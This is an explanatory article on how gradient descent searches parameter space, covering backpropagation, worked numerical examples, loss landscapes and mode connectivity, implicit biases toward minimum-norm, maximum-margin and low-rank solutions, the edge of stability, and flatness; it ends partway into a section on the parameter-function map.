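# How gradient descent produces compact neural networks that are hard to interpret

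## How gradient descent searches a space of parameters

Gradient descent trains almost every modern neural network, from small image classifiers to large language models. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training means finding values for them that make the function do its job well. A program starts with random values. It measures the network's error, computes which small change to all the parameters would reduce that error fastest, and makes the change. It then repeats these steps, often hundreds of thousands of times.

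A trained network usually has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data, yet it tends to work on new data as well. Researchers who analyse such networks find organised structure that no programmer designed, and most of it is hard to interpret. Both facts result from how gradient descent searches the space of parameters.

### From a network to a single step

In the simplest common design, units form layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A popular choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. With its parameters fixed, the network is a function that might, for example, take the pixels of an image and return a score for each of ten categories. Different parameters usually give a different function.

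The loss is the number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. For n examples with inputs x and desired outputs y it is an average,

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where w stands for all the parameters together, f_w is the network's function, and ℓ scores one answer. For numerical targets ℓ is often the squared error. For categories it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer.

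The gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one per parameter: how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases and the others stay put. Taken as a direction in the space of all parameters, it points the way the loss climbs most steeply. Gradient descent moves the other way,

w ← w − η∇L,

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

Backpropagation computes the slopes for all the parameters together. Nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the network would also give estimates, but a network with a million parameters would need a million runs for each step. In backpropagation, the program runs the network forwards once and keeps every unit's output. It then works backwards from the loss, one layer at a time, using the chain rule to turn the slopes at a layer's outputs into slopes for that layer's weights and for the layer below, so that no product is computed twice. Kingma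 and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, point out that computing all the slopes takes about as much computation as evaluating the function itself. Several people found the method independently. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made it widely known with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, which stressed that it could create useful new features, while earlier, simpler learning rules could not.

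### Three steps by hand

Take the smallest network with two layers: one input x, one hidden unit, no non-linearity. The hidden unit multiplies x by a, the output unit multiplies the result by b, and the network computes abx. Give it one training example, x = 1 with target 2, and the loss

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 2)².

The slope in a is (ab − 2)b and the slope in b is (ab − 2)a. The error ab − 2 appears in both, and backpropagation computes it once. Training starts at a = 1 and b = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.2. The output is 0.5 and the error is −1.5, so the slopes are −0.75 and −1.5. The first step raises a by 0.15 and b by 0.3. Repeating this arithmetic twice gives the rest of the table.

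| Step | a | b | Output | Loss | Slope in a | Slope in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.125 | −0.750 | −1.500 |
| 1 | 1.150 | 0.800 | 0.920 | 0.583 | −0.864 | −1.242 |
| 2 | 1.323 | 1.048 | 1.387 | 0.188 | −0.643 | −0.811 |
| 3 | 1.451 | 1.211 | 1.757 | 0.030 | −0.294 | −0.353 |

If the process continues, it settles near a = 1.53, b = 1.31, where the product is 2. Every other point on the curve ab = 2, such as (2, 1) or (4, 0.5), also fits the example perfectly, so the loss is the same at all of them. The starting point and the step rule determine which one the process reaches. A start at (0.5, 1) would have led to the mirror image, (1.31, 1.53).

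The learning rate also affects whether a step lowers the loss. With η = 1, the first step overshoots the curve and lands at (1.75, 2), where the output is 3.5 and the loss is 1.125, the same as before. Min, MacDonald and Vidal (2024), in *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*, review the standard guarantee that if the curvature of the loss never exceeds some number β, every step with a learning rate below 2/β lowers the loss until the slopes reach zero. In practice, people often train above that limit, and the loss still falls, but unevenly.

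Real training differs from the worked example in two further respects. A full pass over millions of examples for every step would be wasteful, so each step uses a small random sample, a mini-batch, whose gradient is a noisy estimate of the full one. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Most large networks also use a refined update rule, of which Adam is the best known. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent slopes g and a running average v of their squares:

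m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², w ← w − α m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Both averages start at zero, so at step t the program corrects them by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. The hats mark the corrected values. Kingma and Ba's default settings are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Because Adam divides by the typical size of the slopes, multiplying all of them by a constant changes almost nothing, and a parameter usually doesn't move by much more than α in one step. In the example above, Adam's first step would raise both a and b by 0.001, although the slope in b is twice the slope in a. When slopes keep changing sign, m shrinks but v does not, so the steps get shorter. Adam remains among the most used optimisers of its type, according to *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025).

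### One moving point

Gradient descent works with one setting of the parameters at a time, which is one point in the space of all settings. At each step, the program computes which direction lowers the loss locally and moves the point that way, and later steps build on the change. It holds in memory the current point and the current gradient, plus two running averages if it uses Adam. Training is often pictured instead as trying out huge numbers of configurations, storing them and keeping the best. Engineers do something similar across runs when they train several times with different learning rates and compare the results. They also save copies of the parameters along the way, but the search within a single run does not use those copies.

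Gradient descent could not try every possible parameter setting, since a run of a million steps visits only a million of them. Even if each parameter had only two allowed values, a network with 1.6 million parameters, small by current standards, would have 2 to the power of 1.6 million settings, a number about 480,000 digits long.

Trial and comparison describes natural selection better than it describes gradient descent. An organism's genotype is its inherited information, and its phenotype is the body and behaviour that develop from it. Mutation changes genotypes at random, meaning that a change is no more likely to occur because it would help. Selection acts on phenotypes. Organisms whose phenotypes suit their surroundings leave more offspring, so their genotypes become more common. Evolution therefore works on a population of variants without needing slopes, whereas gradient descent computes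 the slope for every parameter of a single variant.

Before training, people choose the architecture (the number of layers and units, and the connections between them), the training data, the loss, the optimiser and the distribution that supplies the random starting values. Training then sets the final parameter values, so people do not choose what each hidden unit responds to. Rumelhart and colleagues described hidden units that came to represent important features of a task purely through weight adjustments.

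### The shape of the loss

The loss can be thought of as a landscape, with the parameters as map coordinates and the loss as height. For a long time, the standard worry about neural networks was that a method that only goes downhill might get stuck in the first hollow it reached. *Model Merging* (2026) cites a test by Goodfellow and colleagues as one of the first challenges to this worry. They measured the loss along the straight line from a network's random starting parameters to its trained ones and found a roughly bowl-shaped descent.

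In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) gave a more general reason to doubt that gradient descent gets stuck in poor local minima. A point where every slope is zero is a local minimum only if the loss curves upwards in all directions. If it curves up in some and down in others, the point is a saddle, and there is still a way down. Suppose, crudely, that a coin toss decides whether the loss curves up or down in each direction. Then one flat point in four is a minimum with two parameters, but only one in 2¹⁰⁰ with a hundred. Using results from the statistical physics of random functions, they argued that the odds also depend on the loss. Flat points with high loss nearly always have many ways down, and the rare minima have a loss close to the lowest possible.

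The two-parameter network has a saddle at a = b = 0, where the loss is 2 and both slopes are zero. From there, the loss falls if a and b move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. A run that starts at (0.01, 0.01) escapes slowly. After five steps with a learning rate of 0.2, the loss has dropped only from 2.000 to 1.994, which might look as if training had stopped at a bad minimum. Dauphin and colleagues argued that such plateaus were the main obstacle to training, rather than bad minima. In their test on small networks with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images, flat points with higher loss had a larger share of downward directions.

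The 2014 argument is still influential, but it is not rigorous. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) notes that nobody has verified its assumptions for practical architectures. There are proofs that deep linear networks, which have no non-linearity, have no bad local minima, but these proofs hold for squared error and do not carry over to cross-entropy. Deeper networks can also have saddles so flat that no direction has clear downward curvature. The fear of bad minima therefore looks exaggerated for large networks, though no general theorem rules them out.

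The other surprise was that paths of low loss can connect good minima. Two networks of the same design, trained from different random starts, end at distant points, and the straight line between them usually crosses very high loss. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Halfway between two trained copies of an image network called VGG-16, the test error reached 90%, no better than guessing. They then joined the two networks by a path with one bend. Keeping the ends fixed, they trained the position of the bend by repeatedly picking a random point on the path and taking a gradient step to lower the loss there. Loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the resulting path. Around the same time, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018),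 in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found similar paths with a method from molecular physics that treats the path as an elastic band and moves it toward lower loss. They concluded that minima are better seen as points in one connected region than as the bottoms of separate valleys.

Symmetry partly explains why the valleys are connected. In the small example, doubling a and halving b leaves the function unchanged, so each solution lies on a curve of solutions. The same kind of rescaling is possible at every hidden unit of a ReLU network, and swapping two hidden units together with their connections also leaves the function unchanged. Huang and Deng attribute the connected valleys to such symmetries, and *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) develops the link mathematically. But symmetry is not a full explanation, because networks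 along a path can compute different functions. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of the network at one end of a path with those of a network partway along it. From about 40% of the way along, the pair did as well as two separately trained networks, whereas combining two copies of the same function would have brought no improvement. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also says that networks along such a path make different predictions on new data.

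Most of this early evidence came from image classifiers, but in 2026 it broadened to other networks. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, built low-loss paths for an image generator and for a small model that matches pictures to captions, although some layers stopped short of the exact endpoint. For networks trained on addition modulo 97, *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports a path on which accuracy never fell below 99.85%. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, joined GPT-2 language models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, to others trained with Muon, a newer optimiser. Sometimes the loss stays low even along a straight line, once researchers have matched up the corresponding hidden units of the two networks. According to *BUMP* (2026), researchers showed this first for very wide networks,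 then for ordinary ones and, in 2025, for transformers, the design behind language models.

Minima are not always connected, and the two-parameter example shows why width matters. The curve ab = 2 has two branches, one with both numbers positive and one with both negative. Any route between them must pass through a = 0 or b = 0, where the loss is 2. A second hidden unit removes this barrier. The output becomes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and the first unit can go from a₁ = 1, b₁ = 2 to a₁ = −1, b₁ = −2 in three steps. With a₂ fixed at 1, b₂ rises from 0 to 2 while b₁ falls from 2 to 0 at the same rate. The first unit now contributes nothing, so a₁ can move from 1 to −1 without changing the output. Then b₁ falls from 0 to −2 while b₂ returns to 0 at the same rate. The sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ stays at 2 throughout, so the loss never rises.

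The general results follow the same pattern. Huang and Deng cite a proof by Nguyen that, in sufficiently overparameterised networks with ReLU-like units, all parameter settings with loss below any given value form one connected region. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) describes an overparameterised two-layer network whose best solutions are not all connected, so Nguyen's theorem must require a greater degree of overparameterisation. Zhang and colleagues construct a narrow network in which AdamW and Muon end in zero-loss regions with a provable barrier between them.

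### The data do not pick the solution

If good solutions form large connected regions containing different functions, then fitting the training data leaves most of the network's function undetermined. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) illustrated this clearly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one and trained standard networks on the result without changing the training settings. The labels no longer had any relation to the images, so the networks had to memorize them. They did, and training time increased by only a small factor. The table gives test accuracies for networks trained without added limits on their complexity, all of which exceeded 99% accuracy on the training set.

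| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (image network) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (image network) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |

An Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on over a million ImageNet images with labels drawn at random from 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise.

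According to classical learning theory, a model succeeds on new data because it is limited in what it can fit. If a model is too inflexible to memorise noise but still fits its training data, it must have found a real pattern. These networks can memorise noise, so that explanation fails for them. The usual techniques for restraining a network, such as penalising large weights, do not explain their success either. These techniques improved test accuracy somewhat, but the networks generalised without them, and most could still memorise noise when the techniques were used.

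The random-label networks did not fit the true labels, but even a network that fits them on every training image can be wrong on every test image. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n inputs that have d numbers each. One such labelling gives the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 their true labels and its 10,000 test images wrong ones. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so a network needs only about 123,000 parameters to produce this labelling. Gradient descent on the training images does not end at networks like this.

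The random labels also count against the idea, considered in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), that gradient descent may be able to reach only simple functions, whatever the architecture could express. The same training procedure reached memorising solutions when trained on those labels. Still, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, something in the architecture, the random start and the steps makes training more likely to reach those that also work on new data. Proposed explanations include a bias towards small weights, flat regions of the loss, or functions that a large share of settings compute. The tendency can even strengthen as networks grow. Past the point at which a network just manages to fit its training set, adding parameters often lowers the error on new data again, a pattern known as double descent.

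### Three things called compression

People often describe the preference as compression. The word covers three separate properties, and a network can have one without the others.

The small Inception network takes up 6.6 megabytes at the usual 32 bits per parameter, but a more efficient code might describe the same function in far less space. A random choice among ten labels carries 3.32 bits, so the 50,000 labels in the random-label experiment carry about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. Anyone with the images and the trained network can recover these labels, and random labels have no shorter code, so a network that memorises them can't have a shorter description either. This limit does not apply to the network trained on true labels.

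A network may also make the data short to describe. If it gives probability p to the correct label, a suitable code uses −log₂ p bits for that label, which is one bit at p = 0.5 and about a seventieth of a bit at p = 0.99. The average of this length over the training set is the cross-entropy loss in different units, so lowering the loss shortens the code for the training labels. The memorising network shortens that code almost to zero, but the total description is no shorter because the 166,000 bits have moved from the labels into the weights. Compression requires the description of the network and the description of the data given the network to have a short combined length.

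Finally, a network's activations may discard detail. If photographs of the same cat on a red sofa and on a blue sofa produce the same activations in some layer, that layer has discarded the sofa's colour. This implies little about how many bits are needed to describe the weights. A network that gives the same answer to every image discards all detail and has a very short description, but it is useless for predicting labels.

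Even the first of these properties can be measured only relative to a chosen code. As Sterkenburg and colleagues emphasise, a code that makes one hypothesis short can be swapped for another that makes it long. Counting parameters doesn't solve the problem either. The family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter, but if α has enough digits, the curve can match any pattern of yes-or-no labels on any number of suitably placed points.

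## What theory proves about the solutions gradient descent picks

For some simple models, mathematicians can say exactly which of the many perfect solutions gradient descent will reach. The smallest such model has two weights and one training example. The input is (1, 2), the target is 5 and the model's output is w₁ + 2w₂, so every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). Gradient descent ends at one particular point on the line, and it ends at a different one if the program stores the weights in another form.

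### The shortest solution

Suppose the loss is ½r², where r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 is the error. The slopes are r in w₁ and 2r in w₂, so every step is a multiple of (1, 2). Gradient descent from (0, 0) therefore stays on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), which crosses the line of solutions, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, only at (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first three steps reach (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), and each further step halves the remaining distance.

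The two lines meet at a right angle, so (1, 2) is the solution closest to the origin. Its Euclidean norm, √(w₁² + w₂²), is 2.24, compared with 2.5 for (0, 2.5) and 5 for (5, 0). Gradient descent from a different starting point ends at the solution closest to that point. For example, a run from (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8).

The same argument works for any linear model with squared error and more weights than examples. Each gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its error, so weights that start at zero remain a linear combination of those inputs. Only one solution that fits the data perfectly has that form, the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Momentum and random mini-batches do not change this, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

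A solution with a small norm can still make bad predictions. If the true rule behind the example were to ignore the first input and multiply the second by 2.5, the solution with the smallest norm would be wrong on almost every new input.

### The same model with squared weights

Now let the program store four parameters and compute w₁ = u₁² − v₁² and w₂ = u₂² − v₂². The model can still represent the same functions. All four parameters start at a small value ε, so both weights start at zero as before.

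The speed changes because, by the chain rule, the slope in u₂ is 2u₂ times the slope in w₂, so each u grows at a rate proportional to its own size. The slope in w₂ is twice the slope in w₁, so u₂ grows at twice the relative rate of u₁. By the time u₂ has grown a hundredfold, u₁ has grown only tenfold. With ε = 0.01, u₂ has to grow about 158-fold before w₂ reaches 2.49. Meanwhile, u₁ grows by the square root of that, about 12.6-fold, to 0.126, and its square is only 0.016. The table gives the end points for other starting values, in the limit of very small steps.

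| Starting value ε | Final w₁ | Final w₂ | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 3.000 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 2.038 | 2.963 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.422 | 2.577 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.492 | 2.508 |

Large starting values reproduce the shortest solution, and tiny ones approach (0, 2.5), which is sparse, meaning it has few non-zero weights. A formula in the tutorial by Min and colleagues explains both results. With very small steps, the product uv stays constant for each weight, so the weight moves at 4√(w² + 4ε⁴) times its downhill slope. If ε is large, this factor is nearly the same for all weights, as in plain gradient descent. If ε is tiny, the factor is about 4|w|, so a weight that is already larger grows faster. The tutorial credits Woodworth and colleagues with the general result that, for equal starting values, the end point minimises the Euclidean norm as ε grows and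 the sum of absolute values, called the ℓ1 norm, as ε shrinks to zero.

Engineers had been minimising the ℓ1 norm on purpose for years, in order to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements, for example in magnetic resonance imaging. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, connect the two fields. They show that, when the inputs satisfy a certain geometric condition, gradient descent in this squared form (again with very small steps) nearly recovers the true weights, provided that these are sparse. They also bound how far the end point can be from the ideal. If each weight is a product of two positive factors that start at α, the final ℓ1 norm exceeds the least possible value Q by at most a fraction

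log d / log(Q / dα²),

where d is the number of weights. For the two-weight example with α = 0.01 the bound is 7%, while the actual excess is 0.3%. With L factors per weight, where L is at least three, the bound shrinks much faster, roughly as α to the power L − 2. The price of a tiny start is time, because the origin is a saddle and the parameters take longer to get away from it.

### Classification and the margin

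Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its weights makes every answer more confident and lowers the cross-entropy loss further. The loss therefore has no minimum, and under gradient descent the weights grow forever while their direction converges.

Suppose (1, 2) is now an example of the class "yes", so the model should give it a positive score. Each step again adds a positive multiple of (1, 2). Starting from (3, 0), the weights have the form (3 + c, 2c), and as c grows without limit, their direction approaches that of (1, 2). The starting point therefore doesn't affect the limiting direction, although it did affect the answer in the regression problem.

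Soudry and colleagues proved what happens with many examples. They assume a linear model without a constant term and two classes that such a model can separate. The loss must fall smoothly to zero with an exponential tail, as the two-class form of cross-entropy does, and the learning rate must be below a limit that depends on the data. Then, from any start, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

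where ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t, and for almost all datasets does not grow without limit at all. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. It defines the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as the counterpart, for classification, of the minimum-norm solution in regression.

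The proof relies on the loss having an exponential tail. An example with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as an equally large one with a score of 20. Doubling the weights raises that ratio to about 485 million. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the gradient's direction. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the result to linear networks of any depth and showed that it fails for losses with heavier tails.

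Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to that direction falls only like 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly halves it. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why it can help to keep training after the training error reaches zero. They trained a convolutional image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. As the weights grow, the network makes its remaining mistakes with more confidence. The theorem predicts this pattern for linear models. The proof does not cover this deep network, but the experiment makes it plausible that the same thing happens there.

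### Strong patterns first, and low rank

Gradient descent shows a related bias when it fills in a table of numbers, such as viewers' ratings of films, with most entries missing. The rank of a table is the number of separate patterns needed to build it. In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of a single row. Suppose the program stores the table W as a product of two matrices, W₂W₁, large enough that their product can represent any table. This is a two-layer network without a non-linearity. If the matrices start with small values, gradient descent tends to fill in the missing entries so that the completed table has low rank.

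The reason is again compound growth. Min and colleagues solve the easiest case, in which every entry of a symmetric target table is known, the two factors mirror each other and the start lines up with the table's patterns. Each pattern has a strength σ, its singular value. The network's copy of that pattern starts at strength α and follows

s(t) = ασe^(2σt) / (σ + α(e^(2σt) − 1)).

With two patterns of strengths 4 and 1 and α = 0.001, the network's copy of the strong pattern reaches 3.998 by time 2, while its copy of the weak one reaches only 0.05. The weak pattern is half learned at time 3.45. If gradient descent adjusted the table's entries directly, both patterns would be equally complete at every moment. The factored network instead learns in stages, and stopping between two stages leaves a good low-rank approximation. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli began this line of analysis for deep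 linear networks in 2014. Later proofs cover random starts that do not line up with the patterns, but only for symmetric tables and for measurements that roughly preserve the size of low-rank tables.

It is harder to say what quantity the factored network minimises when entries are missing. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that, with infinitesimal starting values and steps, it is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. They proved this for a special class of measurements, but a two-by-two counterexample from Razin and Cohen shows that it does not hold in general. Let the top-right and bottom-left entries be 1, the bottom-right entry 0 and the missing entry x. Every exact completion has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1. If both factors start at the same small multiple of the identity matrix, the determinant of their product can never become negative, so the loss can approach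 zero only if x grows without limit. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where the two singular values are equal, whereas at x = 100 one is 10,000 times the other. Training therefore increases the nuclear norm while bringing the table closer to rank one. "Low rank" describes this bias better than any norm does, but it is not a theorem for all cases. The bias also weakens when the starting values are large.

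### Flatness and the size of a step

Most of these proofs assume very small steps. Larger steps add a bias of their own, which depends on how sharply the loss curves.

Along a single direction near a minimum, the loss is approximately ½hx², where h is the curvature and x is the distance from the minimum. The slope is hx, so a step multiplies x by 1 − ηh. In the first example, the curvature along (1, 2) is 1² + 2² = 5, and with η = 0.1 the factor is 0.5, which is why each step halved the distance. With a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so the point overshoots the minimum but still gets closer to it. At 20 the factor is −1 and the point jumps back and forth between the same two positions forever. At 25 it is −1.5 and each jump is larger than the last. In general, gradient descent is unstable along any direction with curvature above 2/η.

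Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. It equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Gradient descent with learning rate η can't settle at a minimum with sharpness above 2/η unless it happens to land exactly on it, so a high learning rate rules out sharp minima.

With plain weights, every solution of w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has a sharpness of 5, so the learning rate doesn't affect which one gradient descent picks. In the squared form it does, because the lowest possible sharpness is 40 at (0, 2.5), 36 at (1, 2) and 20 at (5, 0). A learning rate of 0.06 sets the sharpness limit at 33.3, which rules out both the sparse solution from the table and the shortest one. It leaves the region around (5, 0), whose ℓ1 norm is twice the minimum. So even with two weights, a flatter solution can be less simple.

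### The edge of stability

Training often works without the classical guarantee that every step lowers the loss. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness as networks trained and found that it rises steadily until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there. They named this regime the edge of stability. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that Cohen and colleagues documented it across architectures, datasets and losses, for training that uses the full dataset at every step.

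On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges when the curvature is above the limit. Damian, Nichani and Lee explained why networks usually avoid this, and Min and colleagues give a simplified version of the explanation using the loss e^(−y)x². This loss forms a valley with its floor at x = 0. The curvature across the valley is 2e^(−y), so the valley widens as y increases. In an example run, the learning rate is 1.2, which makes the limit 1.67, and the starting point is x = 0.3 and y = 0.

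| Step | x (position across the valley) | Curvature across the valley | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 2.00 | 0.090 |
| 1 | −0.420 | 1.80 | 0.158 |
| 2 | 0.485 | 1.48 | 0.174 |
| 3 | −0.379 | 1.20 | 0.086 |
| 4 | 0.169 | 1.09 | 0.015 |

At first, the point bounces higher and higher up the walls, and the loss nearly doubles. But the walls also slope down towards the wide end of the valley, which pushes the point sideways with a force that grows with the square of x. The larger the bounces, the faster the point moves to where the valley is wide enough to be stable. Min and colleagues prove that, for this loss, gradient descent always converges, even if it starts above the limit. In real networks, the sharpness then tends to rise again, and the cycle repeats.

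Wang and Roberts (2025) describe a second mechanism in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*. They studied how training steps rotate the direction in which the loss curves most. In a model with two multiplied weights, they showed that step sizes below the stability limit turn this direction further towards the more sensitive weight, while step sizes above the limit turn it away. They call this effect the rotational polarity of eigenvectors. It requires at least two layers because it comes from weights multiplying each other. The final version of the paper appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*.

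They then followed a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Its sharpness reached the limit at pass 131, its oscillations grew, its curvature dropped abruptly around pass 149, and it was stable again by pass 154. When they blocked movement along the directions with curvature above 2/η, the instability disappeared. Their proof that repeated instabilities favour flatter regions applies to simplified networks. They conjecture that rotation is what ends the instabilities in real networks.

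Wang and Roberts (2024) give the broadest evidence on performance in an earlier version of the work, *Can Stability be Detrimental?*. They trained 355 networks on Fashion-MNIST and a tenth of CIFAR-10, using the full training set in each step, until each network classified more than 99.99% of its training examples correctly. Accuracy on held-out images hardly changed with the learning rate until the rate crossed the stability limit. Above the limit, accuracy rose sharply, then fell again at very high rates. On all of CIFAR-10, a VGG-19 network's accuracy rose from 67.1% at a learning rate of 0.1 to 73.6% at 3.2, although they did not compute the stability limit in that case. These runs had no mini-batch noise, so it can't explain the gain.

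### The rescaling objection

None of this shows that flatness itself makes a network work well on new data. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues pointed out that rescaling a network's weights can make it arbitrarily sharp without changing the function it computes, so sharpness alone can't determine how well it generalises. In the earlier network with output abx, a solution with ab = 2 and input 1 has sharpness a² + b². That is 4 at (1.41, 1.41), 16.25 at (4, 0.5) and about 400 at (20, 0.1), yet all three settings compute the same function. ReLU networks allow the same rescaling between two successive layers.

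One reply is that training does not rescale layers arbitrarily. With small steps, gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts with two roughly equal weights never gets near (20, 0.1). Kaur and colleagues suggest that standard optimisers may not produce such pathological cases in larger networks either. Kwon and colleagues instead define sharpness relative to the size of the weights, so rescaling does not change it. In the example, the curvature with respect to proportional changes in a and b is 8 at every solution. Jiang and colleagues compared many possible predictors of generalisation and found sharpness useful despite its sensitivity to rescaling.

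These replies support sharpness as a rough indicator of how well a network generalises, but the case that it is a cause remains weak. On newer benchmarks, Andriushchenko and colleagues found evidence that the right measure of sharpness may depend on the dataset. Wang and Roberts themselves report preliminary tests in which sharpness failed to distinguish better networks from worse ones when they shared a learning rate and differed only in their starting weights. In a model that Xu, Beneventano and colleagues solved exactly, SGD favours solutions where the gradient varies little between examples. The data determine whether those solutions are flat or sharp, so SGD has no built-in preference for flatness. Even where flatness does help, the guarantee can be weak. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* proves limits that get worse as the input dimension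 grows. Another argument for flat regions is that they take up more of parameter space. This ties them to the volume hypothesis, which claims that most of the parameter settings that fit the training data also generalise well.

### Realistic networks and Adam

The maximum-margin theorem extends furthest towards practical networks. Min and colleagues cite proofs for all homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Plain ReLU networks without added constants qualify. Once a homogeneous network's loss is low enough, the direction of its parameters approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Points that are not optimal can also satisfy these conditions, so the result is weaker than the linear one. Residual image networks and transformers both have skip connections, which carry a layer's input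 past the layer and usually break homogeneity. The theorem also describes the limit of very long training, after the network has fitted every example, whereas training of a large language model usually stops long before the model predicts all its training text correctly.

The minimum-norm result extends to deep networks if the layers are extremely wide and the starting weights suitably large. The weights then hardly move during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters. Gradient descent finds the function that fits the data with the smallest norm, where the norm depends on the architecture. But networks in this regime do not learn useful features from the data and tend to perform worse, so the proof does little to explain why successful networks work. Learning in stages has more support outside linear networks. In two-layer ReLU classifiers with small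 starting weights, the hidden units first turn towards the average of one class or the other and only then grow. Abbe and colleagues have described a gradual increase in rank as transformers train.

Adam can reach a different solution from gradient descent. In the two-weight example, the slope in w₂ is always twice the slope in w₁, but Adam's rescaling cancels the factor of two, so it changes both weights by the same amount at each step. Starting from zero, it ends at about (1.67, 1.67), which is neither the shortest solution nor the sparsest. In classification, Soudry and colleagues ran Adam for two million passes on a small dataset. It separated the classes but did not reach the maximum-margin boundary that gradient descent approaches. With AdaGrad, a related method, the final direction of the weights can depend on the starting point and the step size.

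Adam also has an edge of stability, in a modified form. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes how Adam and the similar RMSProp oscillate at an edge that depends on the curvature after accounting for how the optimiser rescales each parameter. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists further corrections for momentum and batch size. Wang and Roberts find that flattening persists with mini-batches and has a larger effect than the noise does. Their variant of Adam, Clipped-Ada, restores the instabilities and generalised better. The central-flow theory averages out the oscillations to predict the path of training. So far it covers only training on the full dataset at every step, and extending it to mini-batches is an open problem.

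## Why simple functions fill more of parameter space

The preference for simple functions may exist partly before training begins. Many different parameter settings can make a network compute the same function, and some functions are produced by vastly more settings than others. Picking at random among the settings that fit the data would usually give a function that many settings produce. If such functions tend to be simple, random choice would favour simplicity even without gradient descent.

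### Counting the settings

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) study what they call the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes. In a small enough network, one can count by hand the settings that produce a given function.

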